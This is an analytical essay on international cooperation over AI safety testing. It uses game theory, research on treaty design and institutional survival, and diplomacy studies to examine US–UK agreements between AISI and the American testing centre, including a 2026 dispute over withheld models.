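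Between the two cutoffs, what each side expects of the other matters as much as its interests do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result for two states that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both states pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough, and both race if they fear it less and are nearly level. In other cases, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, or a cautious leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

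If each state prefers a mutual pause to winning a race, they face what *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose T is only 2, while R stays at 3, P at 1 and S at 0. A government that thinks the other will cooperate with probability q expects 3q from cooperating and 1 + q from defecting, so it should cooperate if q is at least 0.5. If R, the payoff from mutual cooperation, were 5, a probability of 0.25 would be enough. Verification can therefore be far from perfect, as long as it makes each side confident enough that the other will cooperate.

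The parties may also have no shared interest at all. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players get 2 points each per round if both skip safety and 1 each if both are careful, which theorists call deadlock. Over the whole game, two careful players expect 59 points each. Two players who skip safety expect 68 each, reduced by their accumulated risk of losing everything, so being careful is better for both only when that risk exceeds about 13 per cent.

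Two publications from the research organisation RAND also examine which game to use as a model. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, includes states' beliefs about costs and about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, according to Roussel and colleagues. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds shared dangers such as misuse and proliferation, which could make cooperation possible. All of this work supports the idea that agreements depend on interests, but the results change with the values that the researchers assign. Fearon made the same complaint about earlier work on cooperation, in which explanations depended mostly on the argument over what states preferred.

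### When one side controls the supply

The American–British arrangement differs from all these games because Britain has no comparable models to hold back. When Washington asked companies to withhold models from AISI in 2026, it was not answering a British violation, and Britain could not respond in kind. A simpler condition describes the American choice better. The supplier shares a model if

value of outside tests + linked benefits > security cost.

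The value of outside tests is what the supplier learns from them. Linked benefits include trade, intelligence and diplomatic support that the recipient might otherwise reduce. The security risks include leaks and losing a head start in repairing vulnerable systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists further risks, including that joint work might improve a partner's AI capabilities or expose other strategic technology. The paper is about rivals, and these risks should be smaller between allies.

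Suppose British tests are worth 2 to Washington and the linked benefits are worth 1, so Washington shares a model only if the security risk is below 3. An ordinary model carries a risk of 2, and Washington shares it. A new model that is very good at hacking raises the risk to 4, and sharing stops. Once American agencies have repaired the most exposed systems, the risk may fall to 2.5 and sharing can resume, although Britain has done nothing different. But the company may have launched the model by then, which makes the tests less valuable. Companies make a similar calculation, in which displeasing the White House counts against sharing.

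Compared with a punishment model, this condition better fits a pattern in which AISI received GPT-6 Astra but not Mythos 5.1. But people can easily abuse it by inventing a suitable disadvantage to explain a decision afterwards. It becomes useful when it yields predictions, such as that Washington will withhold models with unusual hacking skill and share more ordinary ones. If Washington withheld an ordinary model while its trade relations with Britain were good, the security explanation would look weak.

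Britain can try to influence each part of the condition. AISI can find flaws that American testers miss, or protect models well enough to lower the risk of leaks. The government could also threaten to cooperate less in other areas, but this would probably hurt Britain more than the United States.

This is asymmetric dependence. In Fearon's model, the state that would lose less without an agreement has more power, and the weaker state accepts worse terms. An unequal arrangement may last a long time because the weaker side has no better option. The greater danger for Britain is that Washington will keep changing the terms, rather than that the arrangement will end.

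In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave a broader account of this kind of power, which they called "weaponized interdependence". Networks in finance and communications tend to concentrate around a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. In 2012, for example, the payment messaging service SWIFT disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks. A handful of American companies are now hubs for advanced AI, and the US government used its power over them in June and September 2026. But a government that uses this power often gives its partners a reason to look for other suppliers.

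### Does it matter who gains more?

Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states can cooperate without a world government when all of them gain. International institutions help by giving states information about each other and making future dealings more likely. Joseph Grieco objected that a state also cares whether its partner gains more, because the partner might later use the difference against it. He defined a deal's value to a state as the state's own gain minus k times the gap between its partner's gain and its own, where k measures how much the state worries about the gap. If a deal brings the United States 3 and China 4, it is worth 2 to Washington when k is 1 and −1 when k is 4. In the second case, Washington refuses the deal even though it would gain from it.

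Duncan Snidal replied that the worry about a partner gaining more matters most between two states and fades as more join, since a state that gains less than one partner may gain more than several others. Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributed the disagreement to the situations states are in rather than to a fixed preference. A state has to worry that its partner's extra gains will later become a threat if the partner could realistically use force, but it can concentrate on its own gains if war would be too damaging to be an option.

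Fearon proposed a stricter test for Grieco's claim, which requires leaders to fear that a specific disadvantage will expose them to military danger or economic coercion, not just want a larger share. He found little evidence of such fear in Grieco's own case, trade talks between the United States and the European Community.

The US–China talks on AI probably pass this test. Each government considers AI important to its armed forces, and the American chip rules are meant to preserve a lead. Only two countries are close to the frontier, so Snidal's reply gives little reason for optimism. American dealings with Britain fail the test because nobody in Washington appears to fear a British lead in AI. The American claim to be first to test American companies' models sounds more like bargaining for priority. Snidal's argument should apply best to the institutes' international network, where ten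 members share testing methods and none is likely to gain much power over the rest.

### Why a long future can delay agreement

Patience makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it can also make one harder to reach. In Fearon's model, two states must first choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each favors a different one, so each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. A state that cares a lot about the future has more reason to hold out, because it will enjoy the better deal for longer and a year's delay matters less to it.

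If the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year, agreement takes one year on average in the slowest outcome the model allows. If leaders discount by only 5 per cent, it takes two. Tingley found a related problem among states whose bargaining strength is likely to change. A state that expects to weaken has more reason to choose a costly conflict now if it cares more about the future. A government that expects its rival to overtake it in AI might reason the same way.

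Deadlines reduce the reward for holding out. This may be part of why Trump and Xi announced a dialogue in September 2026 before their officials had settled how it would work. But Fearon also expects states to sign vague agreements when they doubt they could enforce precise ones, and the two governments' lists of results fit that explanation just as well.

Washington and London had a similar dispute over who should test first. Both could gain from having two teams examine a model, but the order they choose for one model may become the rule for all later ones, so it is worth arguing over. Fearon's result is clearest when only two deals are possible, and theorists disagree about what happens when states can agree on something in between. American and British testers reached that kind of compromise with their joint tests in late 2024.

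## Which design features make agreements and institutions last?

The American and British governments could have agreed in advance who would test a new model first and what would happen if one side wanted to stop sharing. Research on the design of treaties and international organisations gives some reason to think that a large permanent staff helps organisations last, but it has not shown that exit clauses do. The American–British agreements on AI have few of the design features that scholars have studied. Most of the missing features would probably have changed little in September 2026, although a limit on how long either government could hold a model back might have helped.

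### What each feature is for

A government has more to lose by breaking a promise if it made that promise in a legally binding treaty. The other side gains a legal claim, and third countries may trust the government less. Many countries also require their legislature to approve treaties, which makes it harder for a new minister to drop one quietly. But governments promise less when their promises are legally binding, and a treaty on AI testing could be out of date before legislators approve it.

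A fixed term with an option to renew suits governments that don't know how an agreement will turn out. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist who studies treaty design, argues that states can then try an arrangement for some years and renegotiate once they see who gains from it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. But an agreement with a fixed term can lapse because its members neglect to renew it.

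Exit clauses let a party leave if it gives notice, often several months ahead. The delay gives its partners time to make a better offer or prepare for the loss. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer has argued that a government that knows it can leave is more willing to join and to accept demanding terms, and that its threat to leave gives it more influence over how the agreement develops. If leaving is too easy, though, governments have less reason to rely on each other.

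An escape clause lets a party stop meeting an obligation for a while without leaving the agreement. Trade agreements, for example, often allow a government to restore tariffs temporarily when a surge of imports threatens an industry.

A permanent secretariat is an office whose staff work for the organisation rather than for any one member. They prepare meetings, keep records and look for compromises, and they have their own reasons to keep the organisation going. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) gives the example of the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the agency, the agency's staff lobbied other governments to pledge more, and it kept working.

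That episode also shows why secure funding matters. An organisation that depends on yearly contributions can lose much of its budget when one large member stops paying. The European Commission of the Danube, which governments set up in 1856 to keep the lower river open to shipping, avoided this problem by collecting dues from passing ships. It survived the First World War and lasted until 1939.

A basis in statute means that a national law creates an institute or gives it powers. A government then cannot abolish the institute without the legislature, although it can still underfund or ignore it. A law can also oblige companies to cooperate, which an agreement between governments cannot do by itself.

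Dispute procedures range from a promise to consult within a few days to a court that can issue binding rulings. They help most when the parties disagree about what happened or what a clause means, and less when a government understands its promise but no longer wants to keep it.

### How easier exit can keep an agreement alive

An agreement could last longer if it gives governments a way out. Suppose a government gets benefits worth 3 a year from an agreement and would get 1 a year without it. If it ignored its obligations for a year while its partner kept to them, it would get 5. It values benefits next year at 0.9 of the same benefits this year. About once in ten years, there is an emergency in which the government would lose 25 by keeping its promise, perhaps because imports are about to ruin an industry shortly before an election.

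Without an escape clause, the government leaves in the first emergency, so the agreement lasts ten years on average. It leaves because, even if no emergency came again, the later years of the agreement would be worth only 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 18, less than 25.

An added clause could let the government suspend its obligations for a year if it pays its partner 5. In a year when it does so, it gets 5 and pays 5, which leaves it 1 worse off than if it had no agreement. In the other nine years out of ten, it is 2 better off. On average it gains 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1, or 1.7 a year, so the later years are worth 15.3. That is more than the payment of 5, so the government will pay in an emergency and the agreement will survive. The partner has little reason to object, because it receives 5 that year instead of its usual 3.

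The penalty for suspending obligations must be neither too low nor too high. If it were below 2, the government would suspend every year, since it gains 2 by ignoring its obligations even when nothing is wrong. If it were above about 10.4, the government would rather leave the agreement than accept the penalty. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner made this argument about trade agreements in 2001, using a model in which governments cannot predict how strongly voters and industries will demand protection. Koremenos reached a similar conclusion about treaties in general. In a passage that Debre and Dijkstra quote, she wrote that agreements designed for uncertainty "are less likely to be reneged upon" than others.

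An escape clause in an agreement on model testing could, for example, let a government delay supplying a new model for 30 days if the model is so good at hacking that the government wants to repair its own systems first. The government would have to explain the delay and share its own test results at the end. These duties should be easy to meet when the danger is real, but tiresome enough to discourage the government from holding back every model. Abuse would be hard to stop entirely because the evidence for a security emergency is usually secret.

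### What the survival studies found

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni examined 561 international organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23 years. Members dissolved 58 and replaced 61 with successors, while 48 fell into disuse. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired, partly because few founders set a fixed term.

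Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also used survival analysis, which estimates how each feature changes a surviving organisation's risk of ending. Organisations with many members were less likely to end, and European ones were seven times as likely to end as global ones. Technical and scientific organisations survived better than economic ones. This is mildly encouraging for the AI institutes' network, whose members mostly compare testing methods, but less so for pre-release access, which governments now treat as a matter of security. Her later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, extended the data to 2016 and gave more weight to outside shocks.

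An organisation can also survive without doing much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and counted one as alive only if it met at least once a year and made some progress towards its stated goals. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were "zombies" that kept their offices open but achieved little, and 10 per cent were effectively dead. The Arab Maghreb Union, for instance, stopped meeting in 1994 after Libya refused to take its turn as president, and did not meet in full again until 2012.

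Gray found that organisations stayed active when they could attract talented staff and those staff had some freedom to make policy. If the same is true of national institutes, the staff departures at the American centre and the White House's closer supervision of it are worse signs than its new name. In a later policy brief, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its past record, which helps to distinguish a quiet year from a decline.

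Debre and Dijkstra tested design more directly. They sampled 150 organisations from a list of 534, covering 1815 to 2014, and read the founding treaties for clauses on withdrawal, amendment and majority voting. By the end of the period, 89 still existed, 36 had died, 16 had successors and nine had become part of other bodies.

The size of the secretariat made the clearest difference to survival. In the main results for the years after 1945, an organisation with more than 50 staff had about a ninth of a smaller one's risk of dying at any given time. That estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 59 per cent. Only four large organisations in the sample died, three of them, including the League of Nations, after upheavals on the scale of a world war or the end of the Cold War. Large organisations can still fail, and *The Death of Major International Organizations*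 identified 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815.

Organisations with more developed institutions, such as procedures for mediation and arbitration, were much less likely to be replaced by a successor, but not clearly less likely to die. Majority voting seemed to help only after the first ten years or so. Withdrawal clauses had no clear effect on survival.

The estimate for withdrawal clauses is imprecise: it is compatible with anything from half the risk of an organisation ceasing to exist to nearly four times the risk. The study therefore neither supports nor refutes the idea that these clauses prolong an organisation's life. It also examined whole organisations, while Rosendorff and Milner's argument was about obligations within a trade agreement. An organisation could survive even after its members had abandoned several of its agreements.

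An organisation usually survives the withdrawal of one member. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) examines 488 exits since 1914 and finds that governments often left to seek changes in an organisation and in many cases came back. Their earlier statistical study of 493 organisations since 1945, which included about 200 withdrawals, found that countries left mainly when their preferences had diverged from those of other members or when others had already left, and that nationalism at home was not the main cause.

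The conference paper *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* found that an organization is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leaves. A single exit from a two-country agreement removes half the members and ends the agreement. A departure is therefore much more serious for the American–British memorandum than for the ten-member network.

The studies also leave out most AI cooperation, because they count an organisation only if it has at least three member states and a secretariat. The memorandum, for example, has two parties and no joint office. The 50-person line is for international secretariats, whose staff don't answer to a single government, so it doesn't apply to AISI, which is above it, or the American centre, which is below it. The research is a better guide to what a future international body would need than to whether these two institutes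 will last.

### Do firm designs only reflect firm intentions?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that states make agreements only as deep as they expect to enforce. If they are right, it is hard to tell whether design features make agreements last. An arrangement with a large staff and a secure budget may have lasted because its members always meant to cooperate, in which case it would have lasted without either.

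The figures could make large secretariats appear to help organisations survive even if they had no effect. In an invented example, 50 of 100 organisations deal with problems that their members care about deeply. Members give 40 of these a large secretariat, and the survival rate is 90 per cent for both large and small secretariats. The other 50 matter less to their members, who give only ten of them a large secretariat, and the survival rate is 50 per cent for both sizes. Overall, 41 of the 50 organisations with large secretariats survive (82 per cent), compared with 29 of the 50 with small ones (58 per cent).

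The same problem can hide a real benefit. Governments that expect trouble are more likely to ask for an exit clause, so riskier agreements may contain more of them. If exit clauses also help agreements last, the two effects could cancel out and produce a result much like Debre and Dijkstra's.

Debre and Dijkstra reduce this problem by accounting for wars between members, their relative power, how democratic they are and how similarly they vote at the United Nations. If disagreement among members were the real reason organisations died, at least some of these measures should have predicted their deaths. None did, although members that voted differently were more likely to replace an organisation with a new one. But UN votes are a crude guide to how much governments value a particular organisation, since a state can vote with its neighbours on everything and still not care whether their joint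 fisheries office survives.

Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had ended. They classed an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, so some may count as small partly because they died long ago and left few records. Debre and Dijkstra checked older yearbooks and found that few organisations moved between the small and large groups, so the result is probably not explained by organisations shedding staff as they declined.

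They admit that organisations may be strong because powerful states invest in them, and they leave open what causes what, which seems right. The evidence shows that organisations with many staff usually last, and case studies such as the refugee agency's show how staff can help. But a government could not use this evidence to estimate how much longer an arrangement would last with 50 more staff. To learn that, researchers would need cases in which the design changed for reasons unrelated to the members' commitment.

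### The 2024 memorandum

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, signed a memorandum on AI safety in April 2024. It took effect immediately, according to Akin Gump's *US and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* (2024). Donelan told Parliament about it two weeks later in a written statement, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024). The British government has published a summary of what it calls the key elements, but the full text does not appear to be available.

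The UK Government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), consists of intentions rather than obligations. Besides the joint test and the possible staff exchanges, the institutes "intend to" develop a shared approach to evaluations, do research together and share information. The summary contains nothing about leaving the arrangement, paying for it or settling disputes. The full text may cover these points, though a summary of the key elements would probably have included a formal dispute procedure.

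The most important omission from the published summary is any promise that either government will help the other's institute obtain models from developers, or refrain from obstructing it. The only test the summary requires is on a publicly accessible model. When the White House asked companies to hold models back from AISI in 2026, it therefore broke no commitment in the summary, although the request went against the spirit of the partnership.

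Britain would have had a better argument for getting information. The institutes intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", so AISI could reasonably have asked its American counterpart what the Americans had learned about Mythos 5.1. But the same clause makes sharing subject to national laws and contracts. If the American institute's agreement with Anthropic kept test results confidential, the institute could have refused without going against the memorandum.

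### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Seventeen months later the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a broader agreement on AI, civil nuclear energy and quantum computing. They signed it on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, during President Trump's state visit. In its analysis, *The US UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, the business group BritishAmerican Business counted 27 separate commitments.

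In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, the governments intend to advance the partnership between two institutes, CAISI and AISI, by working towards best practice in measuring AI models, improving their understanding of the most advanced ones and "exchanging talent". The wording on staff is slightly firmer than the 2024 promise to explore exchanges, but the wording on testing is weaker because it requires no joint test. The passage also contains no promise about access to models.

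The deal sets out more procedure than the published summary of the 2024 memorandum does. Either government can end the deal by written notice. It then ends on a date they agree on or, if they can't agree, after 180 days. Ministers were to form a working group within six months of the deal taking effect, and officials were to review progress every year. But the text creates no legal obligations, commits no money and has no procedure for disputes.

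More important than any of this, the deal "becomes operative alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal, a separate trade agreement. With this condition, the two governments in effect wrote issue linkage into the agreement. The text does not define substantive progress or name anyone to judge it, so each government could decide for itself whether there had been enough.

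The United States used the link within three months. *UK-US Trade* (2025), from the UK Parliament, records that ministers described the latest trade talks as constructive on 1 December 2025. The two governments announced an agreement in principle on medicine prices the same day, according to TechInformed. Two weeks later the United States suspended the technology deal. It objected to British rules on digital services and food, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). British officials said Washington had been pressing for concessions outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025).

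Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the deal could resume once Britain made "substantial progress" in the trade talks. This condition was almost the same as the one in the deal's text, so Washington could present the pause as applying the deal rather than breaching it. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) reported that the British government wanted to return to talks promptly.

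The exit clause did not help Britain, because the United States was not leaving the deal and so did not have to give notice. The United States could even have argued that the deal had never taken effect, and that the six months for setting up the ministers' working group had therefore not begun. It is unclear whether the two governments ever resumed the deal.

The pause offers a rare comparison between two designs. In December 2025 the two governments had two agreements covering the same two institutes, and Washington suspended the only one that depended on progress in trade. AISI went on testing new American models, including Claude Mythos Preview the following April, and no one reported that the pause had affected the other agreement, the 2024 memorandum. The newer deal also stated that it did not affect existing agreements, which made it easier to keep the two separate.

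The comparison supports the view that linking an agreement to trade makes it more fragile, but it isn't conclusive, because the technology deal was worth far more to Britain. News reports valued the deal at $40 billion, so suspending it put more pressure on British negotiators than cancelling a joint test would have. The US government might have suspended the same deal even if its text had never mentioned trade.

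### The agreements with developers

Neither of these texts gives an institute access to models for testing. The institutes get that access through separate, voluntary arrangements with the companies. The texts of the American institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed private, so outsiders cannot check how much notice a company must give before it stops cooperating, or whether the institute may share results with foreign partners.

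| Term | US–UK memorandum, 2024 (published summary) | Technology Prosperity Deal, 2025 | American institute's agreements with developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Statements of intent | Expressly not binding | Not binding |
| Testing | One joint test on a public model | Work towards best practice | Access before and after release |
| Start | Immediate | Alongside progress on trade | August 2024, later renegotiated |
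| Exit | Not mentioned | Written notice, 180 days by default | Not public |
| Funding | Not mentioned | None committed | Not public |
| Disputes | Not mentioned | No procedure | Not public |

The arrangements also do not guarantee AISI access to models, even when combined. The two governments can promise to cooperate, but the companies own the models, and a company that has promised access may be unwilling to keep that promise if Washington objects. Preventing this would require the American government to commit not to interfere, and none of the published terms contains such a commitment.

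### Would better terms have changed the 2026 dispute?

When the US government withheld new models from AISI in September 2026, the published terms gave Britain no binding right to access. They also didn't require notice before a suspension, limit how long it could last or provide a way to challenge it. AISI's secure funding kept its testers employed but couldn't get them access to the models.

A longer exit notice would not have helped, because the White House never withdrew from anything. A British law requiring developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain would not have helped with Mythos 5.1 either, because Anthropic had offered that model only to approved organisations in the United States. Such a law would, however, have given Britain a stronger claim to see models on general sale, the kind of power the EU has. A company might then have had to choose between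 British law and an American request.

A binding treaty would have made the request harder to defend. The two countries can make such commitments on sensitive technology, as their 1958 nuclear agreement shows. But a treaty on AI would almost certainly have included a national security exception that the White House could have relied on. The objection that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised also applies here. A president willing to promise Britain unconditional access would have been unlikely to make the request.

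A joint secretariat might have warned AISI earlier, but this would have helped little because AISI already spoke to Anthropic every day and knew it did not have the model. A dispute procedure could have helped more. If the agreement had named an official on each side and required them to meet within ten days, Britain would have known whom to approach. Instead, the matter seems to have depended on a minister's lobbying over several weeks.

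The most useful addition would probably have been an escape clause with a time limit. A 30-day head start would have let American officials test first and secure their own systems, as they wanted. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so AISI would have been due to receive it by 1 October, only 11 days before the British government announced that access had returned. The benefit would have been larger for later models, because AISI could have planned its work around a known delay and Washington would have needed a new reason to exceed it.

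The US government could still have ignored a time limit in a non-binding text. But others can see a missed deadline more easily than a departure from a general intention to cooperate, and officials who wanted to keep sharing could have cited the deadline to colleagues who didn't. Neither government has published the terms on which access returned in October, so it isn't clear whether they include such a limit.

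## How much do personal ties among officials matter?

AISI regained access to new models in October 2026. British accounts credit a minister's lobbying, and no published clause was responsible. Research on diplomacy gives some support to the idea that people who know each other can restart cooperation sooner than strangers. The evidence that personal ties keep cooperation going is weaker. Military alliances between democracies mostly survive a change of leader, and the US–China climate talks continued after the two old friends who had led them left their posts.

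### Four kinds of tie

Rapport between national leaders, such as that between Trump and Xi, helps each judge the other's intentions. A leader who promises restraint may be sincere or may be stalling. Intelligence agencies can count missiles or data centres, but find it much harder to learn what a leader plans to do with them. In a private meeting, each leader can at least watch how the other reacts to an unexpected question.

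Personal ties between ministers are useful mainly because they let ministers reach each other quickly. A minister who can phone a counterpart can find out within hours whether a new restriction was meant to affect an ally, before officials on both sides have defended their positions in public. However, quick access does not give the counterpart a reason to agree, so a minister with nothing to offer may still be refused.

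Transgovernmental ties, the working contacts between officials below ministerial level, produce shared technical judgement. When testers at two institutes run the same experiment, each team learns how the other sets up its tests and which of its results to believe. The testers may also come to agree on which dangers are serious, and can then make the same case to their own ministers.

Between institute staff and developers, reputation matters most. A company that hands over a model without its safeguards is trusting a few people not to leak it, publish a flaw before the company has fixed it, or take what they learned to a competitor. Testers who have kept secrets before are likely to get deeper access. The institute can share in that reputation, but part of it stays with individual testers because the company's engineers know whom they dealt with.

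### The argument that ties change outcomes

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye brought working-level officials into the study of world politics with a 1974 article, *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*. They defined transgovernmental relations as direct dealings between parts of different governments that presidents and cabinets do not closely control. Officials who deal with each other regularly can coordinate policy informally, and over time they may change their view of what their own country needs. They can also form coalitions with their foreign counterparts to win arguments against other agencies at home.

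A coalition of that kind could have helped AISI in 2026, because American testers who valued a second team's work could have argued inside their own government for an exception. But the White House had already sidelined its testing centre in decisions about models, so those testers had little influence. Keohane and Nye's definition also implies that these ties depend on leaders leaving officials alone. Once models' hacking ability made testing important to the White House, officials could no longer arrange it among themselves.

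In *A New World Order* (2004), the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter argued that networks of regulators, judges and legislators already do much of the governing across borders. Their members exchange information, help each other enforce the law and bring their rules closer together. They want colleagues abroad to consider them competent and honest, which gives them a reason to behave well. For example, the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, issues standards that have no legal force, yet many countries have written them into their own rules.

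The AI institutes' network resembles the Basel Committee in its technical subject and informal agreements, but its members have much less power at home. A bank supervisor who reaches an understanding in Basel can often order banks to follow it, whereas AISI can't order a developer to do anything. Companies and ministers therefore have to accept what the testers agree on before it changes how anyone releases a model.

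Todd Hall and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in *The Personal Touch* (2012) that leaders judge a counterpart's sincerity partly by their personal impressions, and act on those impressions. They were disputing a common view in international relations that governments should believe only signals that an insincere government would be unlikely to send, such as the withdrawal of troops. Their claim is about how leaders reason, so it could be true even if leaders' impressions were often wrong.

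Marcus Holmes went further in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2013), arguing that meeting in person does convey intentions, because the brain partly simulates what it sees another person doing and feeling. He drew on research into mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another perform the same action. Neuroscientists dispute how much these cells explain about understanding other people, but his argument could hold without them, as long as people pick up something from a face and voice that they would miss in a letter.

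Nicholas Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies* (2018) argues that the costly signals other theorists emphasise may work only after two leaders have formed some trust, because a suspicious leader can dismiss almost any concession as a trick. Wheeler's main example of success is the relationship between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who met in Geneva in 1985 and in December 1987 signed a treaty eliminating their countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

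### Misjudgement and interests

Neville Chamberlain also formed an impression face to face. After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man whose word he could rely on. Six months later German troops occupied Prague. Chamberlain badly wanted peace, which may have affected his judgment of Hitler.

Ordinary people are poor at spotting lies as well. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined experiments with more than 24,000 participants, who correctly told lies from truth 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Most of those experiments involved strangers and small stakes. Leaders can draw on briefings and sometimes years of dealings, but they also face people with long practice in concealing their views.

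A leader can judge a counterpart correctly and still be surprised by what the other country does. Wheeler examines Atal Bihari Vajpayee, the Indian prime minister, who travelled to Lahore in February 1999 to make peace with his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. By May, Indian forces had discovered Pakistani troops on their side of the line dividing Kashmir, near Kargil. How much Sharif had known about the army's plan remains disputed. If Sharif knew little, Vajpayee could have judged him correctly.

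Sceptics add that rapport tends to follow interests. Gorbachev led a struggling economy and had strong reasons to reduce military spending, so he might have reached an agreement even with an American president he disliked. On the other side, Margaret Thatcher said in December 1984 that she could do business with him, three months before he took power and well before he changed Soviet policy. But one correct guess is weak evidence, especially since people tend to remember the guesses that turn out right.

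The studies of leaders share a selection problem. Leaders are more likely to hold long private meetings when their governments already see something to gain, so agreements would often follow friendly meetings even if friendship had no effect. A better test is what happens to cooperation when new people take over.

### A two-person tie in numbers

Suppose an arrangement depends entirely on one official in Washington and one in London. Each has an 0.8 chance of staying in the job for another year, and cooperation ends when either leaves. The chance that both stay is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If the governments value next year's cooperation at 0.9 of this year's, the effective discount factor is

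0.9 × 0.64 = 0.576.

In the repeated game about limits on training, cooperation needed a discount factor of at least 0.5 when a government's payoff from a breach was 5, and at least 0.75 when it was 9. This tie is therefore strong enough to support cooperation at the lower payoff but not at the higher one. Without turnover, the factor of 0.9 would be high enough in both cases. The tie would last only about 2.8 years on average, counting the first year.

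Solving this by keeping the same people in place would be difficult. To reach 0.75, each official would need about a 0.91 chance of staying another year, which means an average of more than 11 years in the job, and few ministers or senior officials last that long.

A good handover is more practical. If a departing official's successor has a 60 per cent chance of keeping the relationship going, the probability that each side maintains it through the year is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.92. The effective discount factor rises to 0.9 × 0.92², or 0.76, just above the higher threshold. A second pair of officials who could take over would do slightly better, at about 0.78, provided the governments replace any pair they lose before the next year begins.

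The calculation for two pairs assumes that people leave independently, which is often false. A new government can replace every senior contact on its side within weeks, and spare contacts then give no protection. This makes technical staff who stay through elections more valuable, even if they have less influence than a sitting minister.

### What happens when leaders change

The example makes the strong assumption that cooperation ends when the people involved leave. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied whether states broke two-country military alliances before their scheduled end, using data from 1919 to 2001. They distinguished new leaders who drew support from different domestic interests than their predecessors, as when one party defeats another at an election, from other new leaders. A handover within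 the same party would usually leave the leader's base of support unchanged.

In nondemocratic states, such changes were associated with decisions to end alliances early. In democracies, they had no effect on the chance that an alliance would end early. This counts against the claim that personal ties sustain commitments, because an election can break those ties as thoroughly as a coup can. It also suggests that alliances with nondemocracies are at risk partly because new leaders bring different interests. If friendship between leaders were the main thing sustaining an alliance, replacing one leader with another from the same group should endanger it too.

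Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found a similar pattern in alliances, economic sanctions and voting in the United Nations General Assembly. They argued that the way democracies choose leaders and make policy gives new leaders less incentive and less opportunity to change course. In trade, however, a new leader with different supporters made a policy change more likely in democracies as well.

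Cooperation on AI testing may be more like trade than like an alliance in this respect. The 2024 memorandum between the American and British institutes lacked the legislative approval that protects many treaties. But it survived a change of government in each country, so it has done better so far than the comparison with trade would suggest.

Leeds said in *New Rice book*, Rice University's announcement of the research, that countries cooperate only if they believe a partner will not abandon them after its next election. The study covered changes of leader from 1918 to 2018. She thought Brexit and some of Trump's first-term changes might be exceptions to the stability it found, but said political polarisation in the United States could alter the pattern.

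Even a commitment that outlasts the officials who made it may fail when it becomes hard to keep. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states fulfilled their alliance commitments about 75 per cent of the time when war came. The 2009 study's finding about democracies concerns whether an alliance ended early, and keeping an alliance in force is easier than going to war when a partner asks. Similarly, in AI cooperation, leaving a memorandum in force is easier than supplying the next sensitive model.

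### When a departure repairs relations

Turnover can also help. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, observe that governments often say their quarrel is with a leader, not the country. After the Gulf War, for instance, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein would not enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered his successor money and trade, although few expected the new king to change policy much.

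McGillivray and Smith modelled this with the same prisoner's dilemma that theorists use for whole countries. In their model, a government refuses to cooperate with a foreign leader who has cheated it, but resumes cooperation as soon as that leader is gone. Voters in the offending country can therefore end the punishment by replacing their leader. They may do so even if they wanted the leader to cheat, because they want the benefits of cooperation back.

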